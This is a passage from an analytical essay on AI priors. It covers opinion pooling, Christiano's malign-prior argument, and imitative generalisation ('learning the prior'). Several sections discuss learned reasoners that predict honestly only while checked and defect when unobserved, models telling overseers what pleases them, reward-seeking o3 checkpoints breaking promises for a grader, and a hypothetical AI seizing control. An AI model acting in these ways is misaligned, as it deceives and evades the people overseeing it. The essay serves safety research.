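Logarithmic pooling gives more weight to low probabilities. The second expert thinks B very unlikely, which pulls the pooled figure down to 15 per cent. If she had given B no chance at all, the pooled probability would have been zero, however confident the first expert was. One person who is certain that a hypothesis is false can therefore rule it out for everyone. Still, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* reports that logarithmic pooling typically does better than linear pooling on real forecasts.

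The two methods also respond differently to evidence. Suppose everyone learns that C hasn't happened. If we average the experts' original probabilities and then rule out C, A gets 76.7 per cent. If each expert rules out C first and we then average, A gets 78.1 per cent. With logarithmic pooling, A gets 83.3 per cent in either order.

But the result of logarithmic pooling depends on how we group the outcomes. If we merge B and C into "not A" before pooling, A gets 68 per cent instead of 75. Linear pooling gives A 67.5 per cent either way. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), no formula for combining opinions avoids both problems. Some statisticians reply that a pooled opinion doesn't belong to anybody, so it needn't behave like one person's beliefs. This reply is less convincing for a machine, which would hold the pooled prior and act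 on it. The machine would also update that prior, so it seems worse for its conclusions to depend on whether we pool before or after updating than on how we group the outcomes. This favours logarithmic pooling, but designers would have to decide how finely to divide the hypotheses, much as they would with the principle of indifference.

The choice of pooling method also depends on the purpose. Dietrich and List conclude in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that linear pooling can be defended as a procedure but not as a way to reach the truth. They think geometric pooling can be defended as a way to reach the truth, though whether it suits a given case depends on the information behind people's opinions.

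### The duel

It seems obvious that if everyone prefers one option, an agent acting for all of them should prefer it too. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, reject this rule because of cases like the following. Two gentlemen are considering a duel to the death. Each values winning at +1, losing at −5 and not fighting at 0, and each is 85 per cent sure that he will win. For each man, the expected value of fighting is

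0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = +0.10

so both accept. But they can't both be right, because their chances of winning must add up to 100 per cent. If each man's chance is really 50 per cent, the expected value is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2

and both should refuse. A machine that served each man by adopting his prior would help to arrange the duel.

This is an example of what Philippe Mongin called spurious unanimity, agreement that arises only because differences in beliefs and in values cancel each other out. Gilboa and colleagues argue that the men's agreement can't justify the duel, but not that anyone should forbid it. Under the narrower rule they propose, society should be indifferent between two options if everyone is indifferent between them and agrees on the probabilities of all their outcomes. They prove that this rule holds exactly when society's probabilities are a weighted sum of the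 individuals' probabilities, with weights that add up to one, and its values are a weighted sum of the individuals' values. Their rule therefore leads to linear pooling, despite the trouble with updating. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) describes a related result for a society that keeps a set of priors instead of settling on one. Each prior in the set must be a weighted average of priors that individuals hold.

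Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, explain why beliefs need different treatment from tastes. If someone who likes tea swaps drinks with someone who likes coffee, neither has made a mistake, because tastes can't be wrong, but when people trade because their beliefs conflict, at least one of them may be mistaken. They would therefore count a unanimous preference only if there is a single belief that would justify the choice for everyone if they all held it. No such belief exists for the duel, because it would have to give each man a chance of winning above five in six.

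Agreement about probabilities can also be spurious. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) discusses cases in which people agree only because they have different private information. Suppose a safe opens if two switches are in the same position, and two people have each seen one switch. Each gives the safe a 50 per cent chance of opening, and both kinds of pooling also give 50 per cent. If they told each other what they had seen, they would know whether it opens. A machine should therefore combine people's evidence directly wherever it can, and pool their probabilities only where they still disagree.

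### Differences between cultures

Some of those disagreements may follow cultural lines. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a 1984 study in which Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. She attributed this to different cultural conceptions of the person, not to differences in information or experience. They also cite Richard Nisbett and colleagues (2001) as evidence that basic intuitions about rationality vary between cultures.

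Different explanations can lead to different predictions. Suppose a man fails to repay a loan. Someone who blames his character will expect him to default again, while someone who blames a bad harvest will expect him to pay after a good one. Miller's study compared explanations, not probabilities, so we can't tell from it how far apart such predictions would be. But if she was right about why the explanations differ, the two groups might still make different predictions when given the same facts.

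People within one culture disagree too. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles. Respondents disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers.

There may therefore be a single human prior for some subjects but not others. People everywhere probably expect a dropped stone to fall and to keep its shape. Their expectations about one another seem to vary more, and a machine that decides who gets a loan depends on such expectations. If its designers collected judgements in only one country, it would treat the differing expectations of people elsewhere as errors. The designers could instead give each user an assistant with that user's own prior, which would suit decisions that affect nobody else. But a loan affects the lender, the borrower and the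 borrower's family, and if their priors differ, the designers must decide how much weight to give each.

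## Would an AI with a different prior be unsafe?

Some researchers worry that an AI system with the wrong prior could pass every check and still end up working against the people who rely on it. This would be harder to notice than a poor prior in a machine that decides on loans, where the mistakes should eventually show up as losses. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists priors among the things an AI's designers must choose, along with its goals and its way of making decisions. In 2020 Christiano argued that the choice of prior is a safety problem in its own right.

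He starts from the claim that training a neural network uses an implicit prior that people would not endorse. That prior includes programs that reason and have better priors of their own. One of these reasoners may predict the training data best, so the system comes to rely on it. But the reasoner may predict well only because this serves some other goal, and then it has no reason to keep doing so once nobody can check.

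Christiano doubts that a poor prior would handicap well-behaved and badly behaved AI systems equally, even if they are all neural networks. A poor prior does more harm on some questions than on others, and some goals never require an answer to the hard ones. He also says it is unclear how serious the problem will be in practice.

### What training favours

There is good evidence that networks don't always favour the hypotheses a person would. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated planetary orbits. It learned to predict the planets' positions accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. The researchers then trained it further on a small set of examples of the force on a planet. A physicist would have fitted Newton's law of gravity to these examples. The network's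 predictions instead implied a nonsensical law, which changed depending on the data the researchers used.

Networks trained on the board game Othello had a similar fault. They tended to treat two positions alike if the same moves were legal in both, even if the pieces stood on different squares. These networks were trained only on orbits or only on games, so we can't infer from the results what a model trained on physics textbooks would do. But the results do show that a network can predict very accurately without handling new questions sensibly.

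A network's prior can also affect how well safety training works. Wen and colleagues took two saved copies of a model, one that had done well on their tests of generalisation and one that had done badly. They gave both the same kind of further training on 50,000 examples, 1,000 of which concerned safety. Then they tried to elicit harmful answers by writing the first few words of one for each copy to continue. The copy that had generalised well scored 53 per cent for resisting this, and the other scored 21 per cent.

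*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) examines models that behave badly on many subjects after training on narrow data, such as insecure code. Measurements of a model's internal activity before this training helped predict how badly it would later answer particular questions. Both studies support the claim that a model's existing tendencies affect how safely it generalises, but neither tested whether more humanlike tendencies would be safer.

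### Reasoners inside a prior

The universal prior, which gives more weight to shorter programs, illustrates Christiano's next step. A wasteful programming language might require every character to appear ten times in a row. A pattern that needs a 1,000-bit program in an ordinary language would need 10,000 bits in this one, giving it a weight of 2^(−10,000).

But one could also write an interpreter for the ordinary language in the wasteful one. If the interpreter would normally take 200 bits, it takes 2,000 here, and it can then read the 1,000-bit program without any repetition. This gives the pattern a weight of 2^(−3,000), which is 2^7,000 times its weight without the interpreter. A system that started with the wasteful prior would in effect switch to the better one.

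An interpreter has no goals, so this switch is harmless. But Christiano thinks that even in a sensible language, picking programs at random is a poor way to guess what the world is like. An intelligent being could do better before seeing any evidence. It could ignore every hypothesis that doesn't explain why it exists, or under which its choices make no difference, leaving more probability for the real world. Suppose it takes 500 bits to specify such a being, and its better prior saves 800 bits in describing the data. A program that consults the being then has 2^300 times the weight of one that describes the data directly.

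Such a being predicts in pursuit of some goal. It might aim to predict well, or it might want something unrelated and predict well to keep its influence. While someone is checking, both kinds give the same answers, so the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1:1 between them, as it does between "green" and "grue". They behave differently only when nobody can check, or when one false prediction would achieve enough to outweigh what the being would lose by making it.

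The guarantee on the universal prior's losses doesn't rule this out. In the earlier example, it allowed about 1,000 bits of extra loss. A prediction that gives the truth a probability of one in a million adds about 20 bits of loss, so the guarantee allows up to 50 such predictions, and one might be enough. In a discussion below Cole Wyeth's post *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, one reader relied on bounds of this kind. Another replied that a predictor with goals could wait any length of time before making its false prediction.

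### Influence from another universe

In 2016 Christiano described an extreme version of this problem. A very short program can produce complex behaviour, as Conway's Game of Life does by applying a few rules to a grid of cells. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argues that many programs will therefore simulate universes containing beings with goals. These beings might realise that someone in another universe was using a universal prior to make important decisions. They could broadcast a copy of that person's data, so that the program simulating their universe predicted the data correctly, and then broadcast something false at a crucial moment.

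The dispute is about the lengths of programs. A hypothesis that predicts what a camera will record has to specify where the camera is. Suppose this takes 300 bits if the camera could be anywhere, even inside a star, but only 100 if it must be somewhere that important decisions are made. Beings who wanted influence would consider only such places. A hypothesis that includes these beings therefore saves 200 bits on the camera's location, so it is shorter overall if their universe takes fewer than 200 bits to describe.

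Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply that the hypothesis could leave out the beings and just state that the data come from an important place. They think this would be much simpler, and it would be if "an important place" has a short description. But a few simple laws can produce things that would take a long time to describe directly, and a universe's inhabitants might work out for themselves what counts as important, so nobody knows which description is shorter.

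Michael Cohen had made another objection in a 2021 exchange with Christiano, *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. The beings can't observe which events in their universe become the program's output, so they can only guess where to broadcast, however intelligent they are. Christiano answered that they could try many places at once. He also thought that a program was more likely to read its output from something conspicuous, such as a pattern of star-sized clumps of matter, than from one ordinary camera. The beings needn't be very committed to the plan either. If they carry it out with a probability of only 1 per cent, the hypothesis's prior probability falls by a factor of 100, or about 7 bits.

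Wyeth used to reject the argument, but now takes it more seriously because the universal prior doesn't assume that the predictor is part of the world it predicts. But any real predictor runs on a computer somewhere, so the prior may waste probability on worlds where this is impossible. Still, the argument only works if the other universe is simple and produces intelligent life fairly quickly, and if its inhabitants have enormous computing power and a strong interest in universes they can never visit. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior probably isn't dangerous in practice.

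The blogger nostalgebraist raises a more basic doubt in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*. Since no computer can calculate the universal prior, beings inside a program can't simulate anyone who uses it. They could simulate someone who uses a practical approximation, but these approximations have to favour programs that finish quickly, and a program that simulates a universe full of further simulations is extremely slow.

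Defenders reply that theorists often learn from idealised models, and that real methods of searching for a good predictor are inefficient, so a search may find a predictor that reasons more efficiently than the search itself. This reply is more relevant to neural networks than the story about other universes is, because it requires only that training can produce a reasoner with its own goals. The network that learned orbits is weak evidence that training doesn't produce such reasoners, because it learned a patchwork of rules where a good reasoner might have found Newton's law.

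### Saying what looks right

Christiano has a companion argument about facts that people can't check, such as what Alice is thinking when we can only check what she says, or whether the money listed on a bank statement is there. Roughly, he calls such a fact inaccessible if a model trained on the facts we can check wouldn't report it correctly. For example, a model that predicts Alice's words may contain a detailed representation of her thoughts without being able to describe them.

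Suppose we train this model to answer questions about her thoughts. It might learn to translate its representation into true answers, or it might learn to give whichever answers it predicts its overseers will like. The model is already good at predicting what people say, so predicting what its overseers will like may require only a small change, while translating its representation requires a new mechanism. Training may also reward the answers overseers like more than the true ones. If the overseers mark 1,000 answers and are mistaken about 20, a truthful model scores 980 and a model that predicts their opinions perfectly scores 1,000.

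However, a prior that favoured quick programs over short ones might favour honesty. A model often has to compute the truth before it can predict what will please its overseers, so reporting the truth would take less computation. But Christiano thinks designers couldn't adopt such a prior without making the system less capable.

He also worries about what people would lose if they could rely on AI only for facts they can check. He compares this to a company that makes every decision by testing its effect on something easy to measure. Such a company would use up its customers' goodwill and let its software become impossible to maintain, because the tests don't measure those things. An AI system whose goal was easy to measure could use everything it knew to pursue that goal, and might outcompete people who couldn't get the same knowledge out of their own systems.

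Some recent experiments suggest that models learn to please whatever grades them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, usually as judged by an automatic grader. The researchers trained copies of each version on invented documents. One set stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other stated the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise.

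| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted, and its written reasoning often said so explicitly. OpenAI had not given either version any safety training, so the figures don't describe the product it released. A person could also check whether the model kept its promise, so the experiment doesn't directly test what models say about inaccessible facts. It also doesn't show that the network's prior caused this, because the training itself rewarded the model for satisfying the grader. But it shows that a trained model can pursue a grader's approval against its developers' wishes, which makes the idea of a learned reasoner with the wrong goal harder to dismiss.

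Models may confuse truth with plausibility even before this kind of training. Wen and colleagues showed models some claims that were obviously true or false, then tested the models on common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. The models' ability to choose true claims over ones that only sounded true rose and fell during training, as one model's scores on sums had.

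Perhaps researchers could find the truth inside a model without relying on people's opinions. Some methods look for a pattern in its internal activity that gives opposite values to a claim and its denial. Others train on easy questions, in the hope that the result carries over to hard ones. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches on data with distracting features. When the task was to judge the accuracy of political statements, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. A claim and its denial also have opposite leanings, so looking for opposite values isn't enough to separate accuracy from leaning. Combining the two approaches sometimes helped, but no method worked reliably.

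However, honesty can sometimes carry over from one situation to another. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models to give some false answers and then admit they were false, which made the models more likely to reveal hidden objectives when questioned. The effect largely disappeared when the models were trained to admit only mistakes someone else had written for them.

The researchers also used hard questions that a model consistently got wrong. Most of the benefit disappeared when the model's admissions had to match the correct answers, but much of it returned when they had to match what the model believed. This is evidence that models don't always learn to please their overseers. It also suggests that overseers should be careful about penalising sincere mistakes, because a model may then learn to give the expected answer instead of reporting what it believes.

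### Imitating people

Cohen and Hutter think a system that learns only to imitate people is much less dangerous. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let it die out if they did. An AI that took control and let humanity die out would be imitating people very badly, and an advanced imitator should be good at imitating them.

This is a sensible starting point, but it assumes that the system will still imitate people well in situations unlike its training. Christiano argues that a hidden reasoner might imitate people perfectly until it had a chance to do something else. Cohen and Hutter therefore also consider whether such a reasoner would survive training.

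To pass as a person during training, the network would need one part that predicted what a person would do. The hidden reasoner would have to approve that prediction every time, and a component that always output "yes" would work equally well. Each training step adjusts the network to improve its imitation, so training should gradually repurpose the parts that make up the reasoner for something that improves the imitation more. Cohen and Hutter add that the reasoner would have no evidence that its world continued after the current calculation, so it would have no reason to behave well now in the hope of acting freely later.

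They admit that the point about the switch isn't conclusive, because it depends on how future networks are built. The point about evidence is also weaker for a model that has read about how developers train and use AI systems. Training wouldn't necessarily remove that knowledge, because it could help the model imitate a person who writes about AI.

Cohen and Hutter's reassurance excludes systems that learn to plan for long-term goals, which they consider a serious threat to human survival. This exception matters because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, leading developers are greatly expanding their use of reinforcement learning. A system that learns to imitate people and then receives rewards for results is no longer just an imitator.

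### A better starting prior

Christiano's remedy is to start a system with a prior at least as good as that of any reasoner it could learn. If the designers in the earlier example had started with the ordinary programming language, an interpreter for it would have saved nothing. The prior needn't be perfect, because limited computing power restricts which reasoners a real system can find in training.

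Changing a network's starting assumptions can change what it learns. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) varied how many past positions a transformer could use to predict orbits. With a long history, the network learned to fit ellipses, as Johannes Kepler did. With only the last two positions, it learned to calculate gravitational forces, as Newton did. Two positions are enough to work out a planet's speed and direction, and Newton's laws need no earlier history. However, the researchers could recognise the right restriction because they already knew Newton's laws. For a problem that nobody has solved, designers would have to choose the restriction without knowing the answer.

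The remedy also requires a good prior, and human priors aren't always good. If a system started with people's untrained expectations about electrons, a learned reasoner that understood quantum physics would predict much better, and the system would come to rely on that reasoner. Copying people's present assumptions could therefore recreate the problem Christiano wants to avoid. He wants a prior that does as well as possible by the standards people would endorse, and his scheme for learning the prior is meant to find one.

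Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, points out that rewarding a system for generalising as people do doesn't ensure that it will. A power-seeking system could give human-like answers for as long as they were useful to it. Researchers would still need a way to prevent or detect such hidden goals. Shah adds that this method might also solve the problem of unsafe priors, which could make human-like priors unnecessary.

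Tamsin Leake suggests an epistemic state prior, which is a prior over what the user believes, for a system that has to predict what its user would conclude after long reflection. The user might state that she is 90 per cent sure a certain proof is correct, and the system would use such statements to estimate her other beliefs. The usual approach would instead compare programs that might describe the user, and one of those programs could contain a reasoner with its own goals.

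To do this, it would assume that her beliefs follow a few simple rules, so that she gives "A and B" the same probability as "B and A". It would also expect her beliefs to change gradually and to be fairly but not perfectly consistent. A person can be certain that 1 + 1 = 2 and unsure about a difficult theorem, although both are true in every possible world, so the system would have to treat them as separate beliefs.

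Leake presents this as a sketch and says that much of the mathematics doesn't yet make sense. The design also relies on a hypothetical search procedure that has no hidden goals, but avoiding hidden goals is a large part of what the design would need to achieve. One version measures consistency by how many steps of inference separate the user's beliefs from a statement, and favours simple rules of inference. Leake notes that this is very close to favouring short programs again. A reader asked what would happen if the user was badly wrong about something important without realising it. Expecting consistency would help if the mistake conflicted with her other beliefs, but not if it fitted with them.

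## How would a system learn the prior from human judgements?

*Learning the prior* (Christiano, 2020) starts with a set of labelled data, D, and a set of new cases, D*, whose labels are not yet known. D might hold forecasting questions from the last few years, with their outcomes, and D* might hold questions about the coming years. Engineers usually fit a network to D and run it on D*, so the answers depend partly on incidental design choices, such as the optimiser. Christiano wants the answers to depend on what people would conclude if they could study D themselves. He builds up to his procedure through two easier cases.

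### Two easier cases

Suppose a relief agency wants to know which of 50 villages will have a poor harvest next year, and it has 30 pages of past records. It can pay a forecaster to read the records and use what she learns to make a forecast for each village, so it doesn't need machine learning.

Now suppose there are 100,000 villages but still only 30 pages of records. The forecaster makes forecasts for 2,000 villages picked at random. The agency trains a model, f, to predict her forecasts and uses it for the other 98,000. The forecaster judges how well past harvests predict next year's, and the model only has to imitate her on villages from the same source as its training examples. This also works with longer records, as long as only a few pages matter for any one village.

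### Assumptions in place of data

The hard case is when D is too large to read. It may contain billions of examples, and people have time to read only a few pages. Some lessons also emerge only from many cases. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Barnes gave the example of someone who has found that a certain kind of physics problem is easier to solve with conservation of energy than by adding up forces. Their only argument for this may be that they have tried both many times.

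Christiano's answer is to have the system search for a few pages of background assumptions, Z, that can stand in for the data. Z might contain a method for extrapolating trends, some facts about the world and estimates of important quantities. People then make two kinds of judgement about it. They judge how plausible Z is on its face, which gives Prior(Z). They also take Z as true and judge how probable a label y is for a single case x, which gives P(y | x, Z). The model f learns to predict the second kind of judgement, so nobody has to go through all of D. The system looks for the Z that maximises

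log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y | x, Z)

where the sum runs over every pair (x, y) in D.

This is Bayes' rule in logarithmic form. The posterior probability of Z is proportional to the product of its prior and the probabilities it assigns to the labels, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum. Christiano calls the set of assumptions with the highest posterior probability Z*.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if, once we assume Z, one label is no evidence about another. So Z has to include anything we could learn about one case from another. Suppose a drought ruined the harvest in 200 neighbouring villages. If Z doesn't mention the drought, a person judging one village at a time might give each failure a probability of 10 per cent, and the 200 failures would contribute 200 × ln 0.1, or about −461, to the total. If Z mentions the drought and she gives each failure 80 per cent,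 they contribute only about −45. The search will therefore add the drought to Z even if people thought it very improbable beforehand.

### The procedure step by step

Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, describes a simplified version that uses three models:

1. People judge how plausible various versions of Z are, and one model learns to predict their judgements.
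2. People judge how plausible particular labels in D are if a particular Z is true, and another model learns to predict those judgements.
3. The system uses both models to search for the Z with the highest total score. As it reaches new versions of Z, people judge some of them, and the models train on the new answers.
4. People take the winning Z as true and judge labels for a random sample of D*. A third model learns from these judgements and labels the rest.

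Few people could say whether a page of assumptions has a probability of one in a million or one in a billion. Barnes would instead show them two versions and ask which is more plausible, and would compare labels the same way. A model can turn these choices into scores. In a common method, if two scores differ by s, people choose the higher-scoring version with odds of e^s to 1. If they choose A over B three times out of four, A scores ln 3, or about 1.1, higher than B.

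But this measures how consistently people choose A, which may differ from how much more probable they think A is. Everyone might choose A whether they thought it ten times as probable as B or ten thousand times. The size of the gap matters because the search adds it to a measure of how well Z fits the data. Christiano suggests asking people for the ratio between the two priors, which would determine the size of the gap if they can give a sensible answer.

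### The huskies

Barnes illustrates the procedure with photos of dogs. The people who label them know what dogs are but can't tell the breeds apart, and they have no guidebook. Z is a set of written instructions for recognising each breed. Every husky in D stands on snow, but some in D* stand on grass. Suppose also that no other dog in D stands on snow or looks like a wolf. Then the instruction that huskies are large, fluffy, wolf-like dogs fits D no better than the instruction that any photo with a lot of white pixels in its lower half shows a husky.

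People would find the wolf rule much more plausible even if they had never heard of huskies, because the name of a breed normally refers to the dog, not the ground under it. Suppose they favour it by 10,000 to 1. This gives the wolf rule a head start of 9.2 nats, the natural logarithm of 10,000. Suppose also that D contains 1,000 photos, and that a person who follows either rule gives each correct label a probability of 95 per cent.

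| | Wolf-like dog | White pixels below |
|---|---|---|
| Log prior, relative to the wolf rule | 0 | −9.2 |
| Fit to the 1,000 photos | −51.3 | −51.3 |
| Total | −51.3 | −60.5 |
| Probability that a husky on grass is a husky | 95% | 2% |

The photos leave the gap at 9.2 nats, so the search selects the wolf rule. People who follow this rule then recognise huskies on grass, and the last model learns to do the same. A learner that started at 100 to 1 in favour of white pixels would have the same odds after seeing these photos. Averaging over the two rules, it would give the dog on grass only about a 3 per cent chance of being a husky.

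People can be wrong about which rules for identifying dog breeds are plausible, so it is important that evidence can overrule them. For example, counting toes helps to identify the Norwegian lundehund, which has at least six on each foot, but someone might think that rule absurd. Suppose people think one rule 10,000 times less plausible than another, but it fits better by 0.1 nats per photo, which is about what a rule gains by giving the right label a probability of 95 per cent where the other gives 86 per cent. The less plausible rule has to make up about 9.21 nats, so it moves ahead at the 93rd photo.

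Unfortunately, the same arithmetic can also favour the white-pixel rule. Suppose the photographer took some of the husky photos from too far away to show the dog's shape clearly. A person who follows the wolf rule gives these photos a 50 per cent chance of showing a husky, while one who follows the white-pixel rule still gives 95 per cent. Each photo favours the white-pixel rule by 0.64 nats, so 15 of them would overcome a prior of 10,000 to 1 against it.

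A better Z would include the facts that huskies look like wolves and that people often photograph them on snow. A person could then use the snow as a clue when the dog is unclear and ignore it when the dog is plainly visible. This Z would fit the distant photos about as well as the white-pixel rule, and people would find it far more plausible. But a sensible human prior helps only if the search finds a sensible hypothesis like this one, which fits about as well as the bad ones.

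This is a serious difficulty when the rival is a large network, because Z could tell people to copy the answers of a network already trained on D. As Barnes pointed out on AXRP, this would fit D very well, but nobody would know what the network would do on D*. People can give such a Z a low prior, but a large D can outweigh almost any prior. If copying the network fits better by only 0.001 nats per example, a million examples give it an advantage of 1,000 nats, and people would have to consider it about 10^434 times less plausible than the alternative to reject it. Barnes wants a way of writing Z that would expose whatever useful structure the network contains, so that some readable Z could always score better than the instruction to copy the network.

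*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report from Christiano's Alignment Research Center, describes the same difficulty with a deliberately silly example. An AI system trained to bake delicious cakes eventually takes over the world to make people rate its cakes highly. To avoid this, designers could search for instructions that would let a person with AI assistance bake equally good cakes. But the most helpful instructions might amount to "Run this physics simulation, it's great", and the person following them would have no idea what the simulation implied about anything else. The report therefore treats finding out what such a model knows as a separate problem that accounts for much of the plan's difficulty.

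### Why f imitates people

The model f could predict D better if it trained on the true labels, but it could then learn rules that nobody would judge for plausibility. Suppose Z contains nothing about huskies. A person who sees a husky and has ten breeds to choose from might give each a probability of 10 per cent. If f had trained on the true labels, it could have learned the white-pixel rule and would give "husky" a probability of 95 per cent whatever Z contained. Every Z would then score well on huskies, so the search would gain nothing by including information about them.

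In the comments on *Learning the prior*, Charlie Steiner doubted that anyone could stop f from storing facts about the data, since there is no sharp line between understanding text and knowing about the world. Christiano answered that f is trained only to match what a person would say given Z. If the person would say 10 per cent, an answer of 95 per cent is a mistake, even if the dog is a husky. He compared the person to the programming language of a universal prior, Z to a program in that language, and f to a fast way of running the program.

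The model also has to imitate human judgements on D*, so people have to judge new photos in the last step. In D, a person who follows the wolf rule says "husky" exactly when there is snow. A model that imitates her only on those photos might learn to look for snow, even though she was looking at the dog. If engineers then used this model on D*, it would get the huskies on grass wrong and the procedure would have achieved nothing. Christiano told another reader that engineers should train separate models for D and D*, or one model on both, but should never train on D and then run the result on D*.

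Barnes also contrasted the scheme with rewarding a system for making correct predictions and giving explanations that sound reasonable. Such a system could predict huskies from the snow and write a convincing paragraph about wolves, because nothing would connect the explanation to the prediction. In her scheme, people have to predict the labels from Z, so instructions that sound sensible but don't help them do this get a low score.

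### Searching through text

Engineers usually train a network by making many tiny adjustments to its parameters, each in the direction that improves its score. Text is harder to improve this way because it can only change by whole words or letters, and the score doesn't show which change to try. Barnes suggests that people could demonstrate how to revise Z to make it more plausible or fit the data better, and a model could learn to imitate them. Christiano similarly suggests that a model could learn to represent the texts people might propose as compact lists of numbers, which the system would then search. He thinks this might be no harder than searching for a good network, but nobody had shown that when he wrote.

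Christiano argued that Z would always stay readable because its only purpose is to help a person make predictions. But during the search, a network stands in for the person, and networks sometimes respond to text that people can't understand. *BayesPrompt* (2026) searched for questions that would make a small language model give a chosen answer. When the answer was Roger Federer, a standard search method produced a jumble of word fragments instead of a natural question, such as who has won the most Wimbledon men's singles titles.

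Adding a prior that favoured probable questions, and starting the search from plausible ones, made the results more fluent overall, but one printed example from a search with such a prior is still gibberish. Fluent text can also be implausible, such as "any dog on snow is a husky". People therefore need to keep judging new versions of Z throughout the search, as Barnes's third step requires. Otherwise, the search may find text that scores well only because the models predict people's judgements badly.

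Methods in which a language model revises the text have given more encouraging results. In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, Biddulph and colleagues (2026) had one model rewrite a second model's instructions to increase the second model's reward, without changing its parameters. They deliberately used flawed rewards. One favoured agreeing with the delusions of users who trusted AI advice, and the search produced explicit instructions to validate trusting users and debunk sceptical ones. A language model could then remove the objectionable parts while keeping useful advice.

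A reader of this work noted its similarity to imitative generalisation. The work shows that a system can learn in a form people can read, but it doesn't test the full scheme, because nobody judged the plausibility of the instructions during the search. On two of the three tasks, however, no instructions earned as much reward as ordinary reinforcement learning, and the researchers suggest that some strategies may be hard to put into words. If the same is true of forecasting, people who want a readable Z will have to accept worse predictions or find a better way to write it.

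Christiano identified this as one of two main problems. To compete with ordinary training, the scheme has to make finding Z almost as easy as fitting a network to D, and it has to predict new cases from the same source as D at least as well as that network does. But a person with a few pages of assumptions may do worse than someone who has spent years practising on the data. Christiano hoped that AI assistance would let people use a Z much too large to read. Barnes called the scheme a research proposal rather than an algorithm, and said on AXRP that they had no version that seemed likely to work.

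### One hypothesis or many

Christiano's formula seems to find the single most probable set of assumptions, which statisticians call a maximum a posteriori estimate. *Notes on Learning the Prior* argues that this is the most natural reading of every concrete version of the scheme. But Christiano wanted Z to describe a person's uncertainty after learning from D, and Barnes said they had never meant it to be a single best guess.

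His example is the number of people that each infected person goes on to infect, which epidemiologists call R0. Z might include the statement that R0 is equally likely to be anywhere between 2 and 3. If we use only the midpoint, 2.5, we expect one case to lead to about 98 new cases in the fifth round of infection. With the full range, the number could be anywhere from 32 to 243. A hospital that prepared for 98 patients could be badly short of beds.

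A range of this kind describes a state of belief, so it makes little sense to ask how likely the range is to be true. Christiano therefore replaces log Prior(Z) with a penalty for moving away from people's original beliefs, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose people initially thought R0 was equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 5. Narrowing this to between 2 and 3 keeps a quarter of the range, and the penalty is ln 4, or 1.4 nats. Narrowing it to between 2.4 and 2.6 keeps a twentieth, and the penalty is ln 20, or 3.0 nats. The search will choose the narrower range only if it improves the fit to D by at least the extra 1.6 nats.

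Barnes writes that, with this change, the result is exactly what a Bayesian would believe after updating on all of D. This is true only if people's judgements enter the formula in a particular way. Suppose people start with even odds on two hypotheses, that a coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time and that it lands heads 10 per cent of the time. If the coin then lands heads 60 times out of 100, Bayes' rule gives odds of 9^20, or about 10^19, to 1 in favour of the first hypothesis.

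But suppose people give one probability for each toss, averaged over the two hypotheses and weighted as Z specifies. The Z with the highest score then gives the first hypothesis a weight of only about 62 per cent, because this brings the averaged probability of heads close to 60 per cent. To get the Bayesian answer, people would have to judge each toss under each hypothesis separately, and the system would have to average the logarithms of those judgements. The 62 per cent weighting predicts this coin better, since both hypotheses are wrong. But the scheme is supposed to find what people would believe after updating on D, which is a different weighting.

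### Does the network only see familiar cases?

Christiano wrote that once people have judged a random sample of D*, the generalisation comes "entirely from human beliefs". In the comments on *Learning the prior*, ESRogs asked whether this just moved the problem to the network that imitates people, which also has a strange prior. Christiano replied that engineers can draw as many cases from D* as they like, and that networks do well when the training and test cases come from the same source.

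This is mostly right. As the earlier bound on errors showed, when cases are i.i.d., a poor prior mainly increases the number of examples a network needs. Engineers can also measure how well the network imitates people. If they hold back 1,000 random photos from D* and the network agrees with people on all of them, they can be 95 per cent confident that it disagrees on fewer than about 3 in 1,000. But another reader pointed out that two networks of different designs would still disagree about some photos after training on the same judgements, so the network's own prior still has some influence. Christiano later explained that he had meant only the generalisation from D to D*.

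An error rate of three in 1,000 hardly matters for dogs but could matter a great deal for a system that runs a power station. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, described a model that trains on N human answers and then answers another 10N questions from the same source. It can't tell whether it is still in training, so it answers each question catastrophically with a probability of 1 in 10N. If N is 1,000, the model has a 90 per cent chance of getting through training without giving a catastrophic answer, and a 63 per cent chance of giving at least one during the next 10,000. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one in advance, engineers would have to check about 30,000 answers, three times as many as they want to use.

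Christiano agreed that the scheme gives only "a bound on average quality", and that rare failures need a separate solution. One is adversarial training, in which engineers look for inputs that make the system fail and train it on those. But this works only if people can recognise a failure. Without Z, they might be unable to tell whether a strange forecast was a mistake or something the network had correctly learned from D. Z lets them work out what the forecast should have been, provided that Z is good and they use it correctly.

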